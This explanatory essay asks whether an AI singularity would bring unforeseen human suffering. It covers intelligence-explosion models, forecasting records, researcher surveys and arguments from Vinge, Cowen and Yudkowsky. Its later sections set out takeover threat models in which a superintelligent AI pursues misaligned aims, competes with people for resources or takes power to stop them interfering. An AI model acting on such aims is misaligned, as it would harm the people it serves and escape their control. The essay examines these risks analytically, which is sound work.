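# Would an AI Singularity Bring Unforeseen Human Suffering?

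## What the claim says and what a singularity would be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI smarter than people drives technological change so fast that old ways of predicting human affairs fail. Many people who expect a singularity believe both that nobody can foresee its results and that some of those results would make people suffer. These beliefs are in tension, because someone who cannot foresee the results seems to have no more reason to expect bad ones than good ones. Whether the beliefs can be reconciled depends on what "singularity", "unforeseen" and "suffering" mean, and on how much suffering the person has in mind.

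### Three classic statements

The oldest statement of the singularity idea is second-hand. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported it in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir written after the death of his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam put the memoir's preceding sentence in quotation marks but not this remark, so the wording may be Ulam's own. The remark doesn't mention AI or predict harm, and human affairs as we know them could end in many ways, some of them welcome.

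The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which imagines a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. The usual word now is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts in almost every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favoured building it, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Yet Good asked of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

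Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected a singularity between 2005 and 2030, and thought it could also come by routes other than AI, such as brain implants and improved human biology. Vinge held both of the beliefs in the claim, writing of an "opaque wall" across the future and also thinking that what lay behind it might be "pretty bad".

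### How the feedback loop would work

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) breaks Good's brief argument into parts that researchers can try to measure. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies now automating their own research. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can start using a better program almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

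In this loop, AI systems take over research tasks that people used to do. As the systems improve, they do more of these tasks and do them faster, which has the same effect as the company hiring more researchers. This larger workforce builds an AI system that is better or needs less computing power to run. The company then uses the new system for research, so the next round starts with more and better workers.

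Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million, assuming expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. They divided the amount of text the computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task that would take a researcher a day. AI already does part of the work in the loop. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for the loop to set off an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably close.

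Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains r in terms of doublings. If doubling research input doubles software quality, r is 1; if it quadruples quality, r is 2. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means proportionally more labour. If r is 1.4, doubling the labour multiplies software quality by about 2.6. Labour for the next turn then grows by the same factor, so the next gain is larger. If r is 0.7, doubling the labour multiplies quality by only about 1.6, each later gain is smaller, and progress fades.

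Chan and colleagues put this into an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1.

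Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be about ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

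If the doubling times kept shrinking for ever, all the doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would then be infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a curve that rises to a vertical line at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen. Ord shows that the curve can reach a vertical line only if the time for one turn of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that some curves grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming vertical. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that r must eventually fall below 1, when AI reaches physical and computational limits. The singularity that matters for human affairs would therefore be a finite period of months or years in which change outran people's ability to predict it.

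The estimates of r are less reliable than the arithmetic built on them. Ho and Whitfill used counts of published papers to approximate research effort, and only one of their three 90% intervals, the one for language models, lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also co-wrote the later paper, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

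Chan and colleagues describe three other frictions besides diminishing returns. Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time however clever the researcher is, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. The data constraint varies by field. A model can learn from its own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence or none on the hard-to-automate tasks and slow steps.

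Limited computing power could overturn the result. When Ho and Whitfill assume that the stock of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce grows, all their estimates fall by about two-thirds, to below 1. The 17-month calculation does not include this limit. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments and may get better at it, but they concede that nobody has the data to settle the question. Faster AI progress in general would not settle it either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such an advance can speed up progress whether or not the loop has started.

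### What counts as unforeseen

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the classic account of unexpected results, the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have results that the actors did not expect. He counted something as a consequence only if it would not have happened without the act. The rule is useful here because some people would fall ill or lose work during a singularity for reasons unrelated to it.

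Merton's list of causes begins with ignorance and error. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want one result so badly that they do not look at the others. People's values may also require an act regardless of its consequences. Last, a prediction can change the thing predicted. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever more miserable, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped to slow the trend. Only ignorance fits a future that no one could have known. A company that rushes out a model to beat a rival better fits immediacy of interest, because someone might have foreseen the consequences if anyone had stopped to look.

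Later writers mostly say "unintended consequences", which blurs the distinction between unintended and unforeseen ones. Suppose a firm replaces its call centre with AI. The managers know that the staff will lose their jobs. They accept this but don't aim for it, so the job losses are foreseen but unintended. The town's only clinic then closes because the staff's health insurance had been paying for most of it. If the managers never considered that this might happen, the closure is also unforeseen.

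An unforeseen consequence is a result that those who built or released a technology did not expect. Often they expect the kind of result but miss its size, timing or form. Chan and colleagues name cyberattacks and disrupted labour markets among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, so neither could come as a complete surprise, though an attack on a particular hospital might. This makes it less awkward to predict harm while calling it unforeseen, just as a lawyer can be sure that a 900-page tax law contains loopholes without being able to point to one. Some awkwardness remains, because the lawyer is drawing on experience of other tax laws and there has been no earlier singularity to learn from.

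Merton also warned against treating "unanticipated" as if it meant "undesirable". Some unforeseen effects are good, so anyone who predicts unforeseen suffering has to give reasons to expect both that a singularity would have unforeseen effects and that those effects would include suffering.

### Suffering, extinction and net loss

Human suffering means serious harm that living people feel, such as illness, want, fear, grief or loss of freedom. Extinction need not involve suffering. If everyone died suddenly and painlessly, humanity would lose its whole future, but nobody would suffer. People might also survive a singularity and live in misery for centuries. Vinge wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and asked readers to think of how people treat animals. Vinge's own example was humanlike machine minds confined to narrow labour, which is not human suffering, but the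 comparison with animals applies equally to people.

Suffering is also different from a net loss of welfare, which means that people on the whole end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a technology cured a hundred million people and ruined the lives of five million, total welfare would probably rise, but the five million would still suffer. Welfare can also fall with little suffering, for instance if comfortable people all became slightly less content.

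### Four claims in one

The sentence "a singularity would bring unforeseen human suffering" can carry any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A singularity would have results that its makers did not expect.
2. Some of these surprises would be harmful.
3. Some of the harm would reach people as suffering.
4. The suffering would be very large, or would outweigh the gains.

All four claims concern what would follow if a singularity happened, so a person who thinks that r is well below 1 and expects no singularity can accept all of them. Vinge thought a singularity was close to inevitable, but still allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all".

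A singularity would bring surprises almost by definition, since it is a period in which old ways of predicting fail. It takes little more to conclude that some surprises would be harmful, as long as there are many of them and nothing has filtered out the bad ones. The step from harm to suffering takes some argument, because harm can leave people's lives largely intact. For example, a surprise may wipe out a company's value while its employees find other work within the month.

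The last claim, that the suffering would be very large or would outweigh the gains, is much harder to support. Its first part concerns only the amount of suffering, while the second also requires an estimate of the good a singularity would do, including the suffering it would end. The suffering could be very large and still not outweigh the gains, as in the example of the hundred million people cured and the five million ruined. A doctor who expects AI to cure most cancers within a few years can therefore accept that a singularity would surprise its makers, that some of the surprises would do harm and that people would suffer as a result, and still want it to happen.

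## The view that no one can foresee the outcome

Nearly everyone who expects a singularity accepts that it would surprise its makers. Some argue that nobody can know what the surprises would be, so a confident forecast of suffering has no better basis than one of bliss.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge took his image of an "opaque wall" across the future from the experience of science-fiction writers. Those who keep close to real science extrapolate from present trends. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away. By 1993, Vinge wrote, their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to beings that no human author could portray.

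Extrapolation fails at a singularity because it assumes that minds like ours will go on making the decisions. Vinge thought that many people pictured superintelligence as a human-like mind running very fast, which he called "weak superhumanity". He was more interested in minds that differ from ours in kind, as ours differ from a dog's. He doubted that a dog thinking for a thousand years would reach one human insight, and a person trying to work out the plans of such a superintelligence may be in the same position. He could describe the months after a singularity only by analogy, chiefly with the rise of humankind.

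Vinge still made predictions. He was sure, for example, that competition would defeat any ban on the technology, because a ban would only let someone else get it first. That is a forecast about people, and his claim that the future can't be foreseen applies mainly to superhuman minds. Even their behavior may be partly predictable. Under what later writers call Vingean uncertainty, an observer can't predict a smarter agent's moves but can be fairly sure that it will achieve its goals.

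### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. His argument assumes only that AI is a radically new technology, not that it will produce superhuman minds. Cowen argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. A printer in 1460 could have explained how the press worked, but could not have known what other people would do with cheap books over the next four centuries. Cowen credits the press with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and also links it to the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He grants that people can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but denies that anyone can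 forecast their medium- or long-term effects.

Cowen also argues that thoughtful people become pessimists because destruction is easier than creation, and therefore easier to describe. One sentence is enough to describe an AI releasing a virus that kills everyone. Nobody could write out how billions of people would adjust their work, laws and habits to a new technology, because that kind of order grows out of countless separate decisions, as the economist Friedrich Hayek stressed. Cowen therefore expects anyone who reasons about the future from a blank slate to grow gloomier the longer they go on, whether or not the danger is real. His conclusion is "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and he treats extinction through AI as one distant possibility among many.

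Cowen still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, and has helped to fund it. He also anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, and that a country that holds back may get the upheaval without the benefits.

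Although Cowen is agnostic about the outcome, he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. He also thinks the absolute amount of bad disruption will be high. Applied to a singularity, his view implies that it would bring surprises, some of them harmful, and that the harm could be great but would not exceed the gains.

Whether an agnostic can say that the good will outweigh the bad depends on how much is unknown. *Knightian uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, describes a condition, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Radical uncertainty also includes cases where people do not know what the outcomes might be. In either case, an agnostic cannot make that claim or call every scenario "pretty unlikely", because both are statements of probability.

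Cowen must therefore mean that nobody can foresee the details, but that earlier radical technologies turned out well on balance and AI probably will too. This position is coherent, but it is still a forecast, and it depends on AI being comparable to fire and the printing press. Vinge had already rejected such comparisons, writing that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

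Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, a bad outcome may not be. Suppose AI could cause mass suffering in 200 independent ways, each with a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 33%. The same calculation applies to 200 unlikely benefits, so it doesn't show that harm is probable. But a person can accept everything Cowen says about scenarios and still be worried. As the blogger Scott Alexander objected to Cowen, uncertainty alone is no reason to expect safety.

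### The demand for details

Cowen complains that disaster is too easy to describe, while other sceptics say nobody has described one convincingly and ask for detailed, plausible scenarios. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that people worried about superintelligence can't fully meet this demand. A superintelligence would see possibilities that people do not, so people should expect to miss some of what it could do.

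Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes". If a person can set out a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. An argument strong enough to convince everyone would probably lead people to act and avert the danger, as in Merton's example of a self-defeating forecast. The most direct proof would be a working plan for catastrophe, which responsible people hesitate to write or publish. Nielsen is writing about extinction, but the first paradox applies equally to suffering.

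His example of a failed demand for plausibility is Admiral William Leahy's claim that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. His claim was reasonable given what most explosives experts knew, because the idea that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, makes no sense without nuclear physics.

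The same history also supports the sceptics, as Nielsen partly concedes. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, they could say which materials would split and why the reaction would run away. Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to ask for that kind of detail. His paradoxes explain why the lack of a scenario is weak evidence of safety, but they aren't evidence of danger, because an unimaginable cure is as hard to describe as an unimaginable weapon. Anyone who relies on them still needs reasons for fear based on general features of a singularity, such as its speed or the machines' aims.

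### How Vinge's predictions turned out

Vinge's predictions are old enough to partly test whether anyone can foresee the effects of AI. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years of that period remain. Vinge based his dates on the growth of computing power. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain within 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 6% thought that superintelligence was already here. But 22% said that AI already matched a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work.

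Vinge also correctly predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work. AI now does a good deal of programming and research. He expected mass technological unemployment to follow as the singularity approached, but large effects on employment had not appeared by October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

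Vinge wrote in 1993 that people vastly underestimated the power of the internet, and he was right. He also thought that joining people more closely to computers was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, but so far AI alone has made much more progress. He foresaw the growth of machine ability better than how it would come about or how it would affect workers.

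### The wider forecasting record

One author's successes could be luck. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky sought a fairer test by looking for people who had thought carefully about developments somewhat like AI and had not become famous because their predictions came true. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score their predictions. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time.

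These hit rates are hard to interpret, because it is easier to predict that computers will get smaller than that people will live on the Moon. Still, the rates are too high for foresight over decades to be hopeless. But they don't address Cowen's main point, because someone can predict a device correctly and have no idea whether it will make people's lives better or worse.

Todd scored recent forecasts about AI itself, drawing on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Todd, who took part, found that nearly everyone had expected too little of AI.

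| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
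| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme, was fairly accurate, as events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd explains his own errors by saying that he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. Extending the new trend would have given better forecasts. The growth of AI's abilities was therefore more regular than most forecasters believed, which counts against the view that it can't be predicted.

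AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd. This small tracker follows the most widely publicized predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The other four were too optimistic about speed. But the correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a measurable ability, while three of the failed ones concerned work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

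Even careful forecasters find the timing of AI progress harder to predict than its direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, estimated when AI would match people by comparing the growth of computing power with rough guesses at how much human-level AI would need. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that Cotra had correctly expected more computing power to drive progress, but that her central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

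Radiology shows why effects on people are even harder to predict. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would read scans better than people within five years and that the profession would disappear. He understood the technology very well but had a poor understanding of hospitals. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later explanation that he had not considered that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to order more scans. He had also based his view of the whole profession on a former student who disliked company and only interpreted images. About a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the United States, and the country still needs radiologists.

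Forecasting AI's effects on society requires forecasting its abilities, and also prices and the behavior of customers, employers and lawmakers. More than 100 experts produced the International AI Safety Report. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they think the social impact of a given level of ability also depends on where people deploy AI, how they use it and how others respond. In a survey described in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public considered the same scenarios. Even those who agreed that AI would progress rapidly disagreed enormously about its effect on the economy.

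The writer Richard Hanania draws the line in the same place. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he accepts that people in the industry were right about how fast AI would improve, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd points out that most forecasters made one correct social prediction, that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic output by now. But a forecast of little change is the easiest to get right in ordinary times, and by definition it fails in a singularity.

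This supports Cowen's view more than the table does. Todd's comparison covers 18 months, and Cowen never denied that people can forecast the short term. Whether people suffer depends on social effects, which forecasters have found hardest to predict.

### What AI researchers expect

Most experts give odds when asked about the outcome, which suggests they don't consider it entirely unknowable, but their answers vary widely. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 by the research project AI Impacts, reports a round of the largest recurring survey. AI Impacts conducted this round in December 2024, questioning people who had published at leading AI venues. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly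 permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

In the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, the median was 5%. Of those respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers on both sides therefore hold a milder version of Cowen's view, leaning one way without ruling out the other outcome.

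Forecasts of AI progress shift with the wording of the question and vary widely between experts. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, the 50% year was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even wider gap of about 69 years in the 2023 round. People who knew the date would not move it by half a century because the wording changed. The same review describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Todd reported that by October 2026 AI seemed to have solved one already, though formal validation could take several years.

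O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because such surveys hide the uncertainty normal in science. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked 4,260 AI researchers about their attitudes. About 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. When asked for their greatest worry, only 3% named an existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% lost jobs.

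These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. They are more relevant to suffering than answers about extinction are. But the respondents were judging AI as a whole, and few of them had a singularity in mind. Both surveys are also from 2024, before most of the progress that Todd describes. In the small poll of October 2026, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29% expected it to be bad.

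### Why the two camps talk past each other

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that Cowen was wrong to call AI progress unpredictable, so his claim that nobody can predict the danger deserves less trust. Aschenbrenner recalls that Karnofsky had suggested human-level AI might come soon, and that Cowen had replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Rapid progress followed. Aschenbrenner argues that the people who had seen it coming, including the founders of Anthropic and leading figures at OpenAI, are the ones who now worry about controlling AI.

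Aschenbrenner's point about Cowen's record is fair, but it supports less than he wants, because being good at predicting what AI will be able to do doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting the harm it will cause. Hinton also foresaw much of what AI would be able to do, but he misjudged how it would affect radiologists.

Aschenbrenner has a better argument that doesn't need such a forecast. He writes that stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems during the Cold War. Nobody had to predict the geese to see that a country with nuclear weapons needs reliable control over them. If AI will be at least as powerful as those weapons, and engineers don't yet know how to control it reliably, that is enough reason to act. An agnostic can accept this argument because it depends on the present state of engineering and a general judgement about power. Cowen's support for alignment research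 suggests that he partly accepts it. The two men disagree less than their tone implies. Aschenbrenner also expected the good to outweigh the bad, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thinks many such disagreements come from different habits of speech. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he contrasts people who report what their reasoning implies with people who first adjust for flaws in it that they can't see. Suppose a woman's reasoning points to a 90% chance of catastrophe, but she thinks there is an even chance that it is mistaken in some way she can't identify, in which case she would fall back on 10%. She would say 90% under the first habit and 50% under the second, though her beliefs are the same. A listener with the second habit hears "90%" as a claim to near-magical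 foresight, and he disputes that claim without ever getting to her reasons. Ngo advises her to say that she sees very few ways for things to go well, which the listener can discuss whatever he thinks about forecasting.

Ngo's advice would prevent a lot of wasted argument, but it can't settle the dispute with Cowen. If the woman's fallback were 50% instead of 10%, her overall figure would be 70%. One commenter on the post observed that doubting one's model is comforting only if the fallback is comforting. Cowen falls back on the history of technology, which he sees as mostly good. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether people should reason about AI as they do about earlier technologies at all, and Ngo replied that he didn't know whether the misunderstanding with Cowen was avoidable.

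### What would change an agnostic's mind

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be relevant to whether a singularity is coming. METR published some in November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Cotra herself called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Publishing the data would give an agnostic reason to take the prospect of a singularity more seriously, but not yet to expect it to hurt people.

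The most persuasive evidence against this view would be a run of successful forecasts about people. Forecasters would have to name an effect, such as the loss of a particular kind of job or a rise in a particular illness, give a date several years ahead, and say in advance what result would count as failure. Vinge's prediction of technological unemployment is one candidate. If it came true as AI took over more work, the future would seem easier to foresee than he thought. Repeated failures like Hinton's would support Cowen, as would serious harms that nobody had predicted.

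Some forecasts will be tested soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. If it happens then, an agnostic will have to concede that someone foresaw the event and roughly when it would come. The agnostic can then compare what *AI 2027* said would happen to people with what actually happens.

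## The view that most outcomes nobody chose would be bad for people

Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI agree with the agnostics that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, but they think its effect on people is easier to predict. They expect that a superintelligence would achieve whatever it aimed at, and that people would lose nearly everything they value unless its builders had managed to aim it at human wellbeing.

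### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess is the usual illustration of Vingean uncertainty. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its next move. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But they knew it was designed to win and was very good at chess, so they could be more confident about the result than about any single move. The name comes from Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind greater than his own. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

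Being unable to predict a skilled player's moves is different from plain ignorance, as a comparison with a random player shows. Suppose an onlooker gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5% chance, and a second machine picks its moves at random with those same chances. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and the other to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to her, she suspects that she has missed something, but a bad-looking move by the random machine is probably just bad.

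Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar case in his October 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player who watches Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster would guess the same moves for both men. Her belief that Kasparov is better is still useful, because she can use it to predict the likely winner.

So a person can roughly predict the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, though this depends on the starting position. A blogger lost only one of ten games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, when the program started without its queen. A superintelligence with no money, machines or allies might be at a similar disadvantage, but one that companies already used across the economy would not.

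Even if a superintelligence will get what it aims at, the onlooker can't predict what that means for people without knowing the aim. Deep Blue's programmers chose its aim, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would be trying to do. Yudkowsky answers that the details hardly matter, because almost any aim would turn out badly for people.

### The narrow target

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts and that losing a single one can ruin the outcome. In his best-known example, an AI with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another AI might produce the feeling of making a discovery or finding love when nobody had discovered anything or met anyone. Yudkowsky thinks that omitting any one of several values, though not every value, would be ruinous. He doesn't expect an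 AI without boredom to notice the omission and correct it, because the human need for novelty is a product of evolution. He expects most AIs to explore only as much as their aims require and then repeat whatever works best.

Ordinary wellbeing also depends on many things at once. Someone with plenty of food and money can still be miserable because they are in constant pain or have nobody to talk to. Suppose that a decent life has 20 requirements, and that an AI with other aims has a 90% chance of leaving each one intact. If those chances are independent, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 survive. But they may not be independent. An AI that aimed at "whatever these people need" would tend to preserve them all, so much depends on whether engineers can give an AI such an aim.

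An AI could harm people without hating them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that aims to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Resources and continued operation are useful for a great many aims, an idea known as the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI might therefore compete with people for the resources they need to live, or take power from them to stop them interfering.

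The argument also assumes that a very intelligent system could have almost any aim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that an AI would be dangerous only if its intelligence included the ability to reflect on its goals, and that such an AI would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems right to me, but it shows only that intelligence and bad aims can go together, not how often they would.

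In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Huntington's (2026) review in *Family Medicine* quotes their remark that the human qualities we value "are not maximally useful". A superintelligence might understand joy and wonder, but it would preserve them only if it cared about them, and its makers would have to work to make it care.

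In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care a little about people and the outcome could still be bad for them. They are answering the natural objection that an AI trained on human writing would surely care a little, and that a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources would be enough for everyone to live well. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. One preference can also distort another. People who love nature might still remove its more agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit the humans. They offer these as examples, not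 predictions.

The examples show that many possible outcomes would be bad, but not how likely a bad outcome is. Most points on a wall lie outside the bullseye, but how often an archer misses depends on the archer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued similarly in 2015 that human intentions, training methods and technical limits would constrain the aims of real systems. Bales and colleagues advise both sides to pay more attention to the aims that AI systems are likely to have, and less to all the aims they could have. A separate argument, that random changes to a well-adjusted system usually damage it, requires no assumption about an AI's aims.

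### A theorem about incomplete aims

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it is harmful to pursue a proxy objective, a measurable goal that captures only part of what people want. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can change them only through a robot, whose objective counts some of these attributes and omits at least one. The person is always better off with more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective towards the highest it can reach, or without limit if there is no highest value, and nobody ever changes the objective.

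A small example, simpler than theirs, shows what goes wrong. Suppose that factories and farms compete for ten units of land, with a units for factory goods and b for food. Human welfare is

W = ln a + ln b, where a + b can be at most 10

The logarithms give each good diminishing returns, so an extra unit of food matters much more to hungry people than to well-fed ones. The AI's objective includes only a. The AI starts with one unit of each good and uses the idle land first.

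| Factory land (a) | Farm land (b) | Welfare (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

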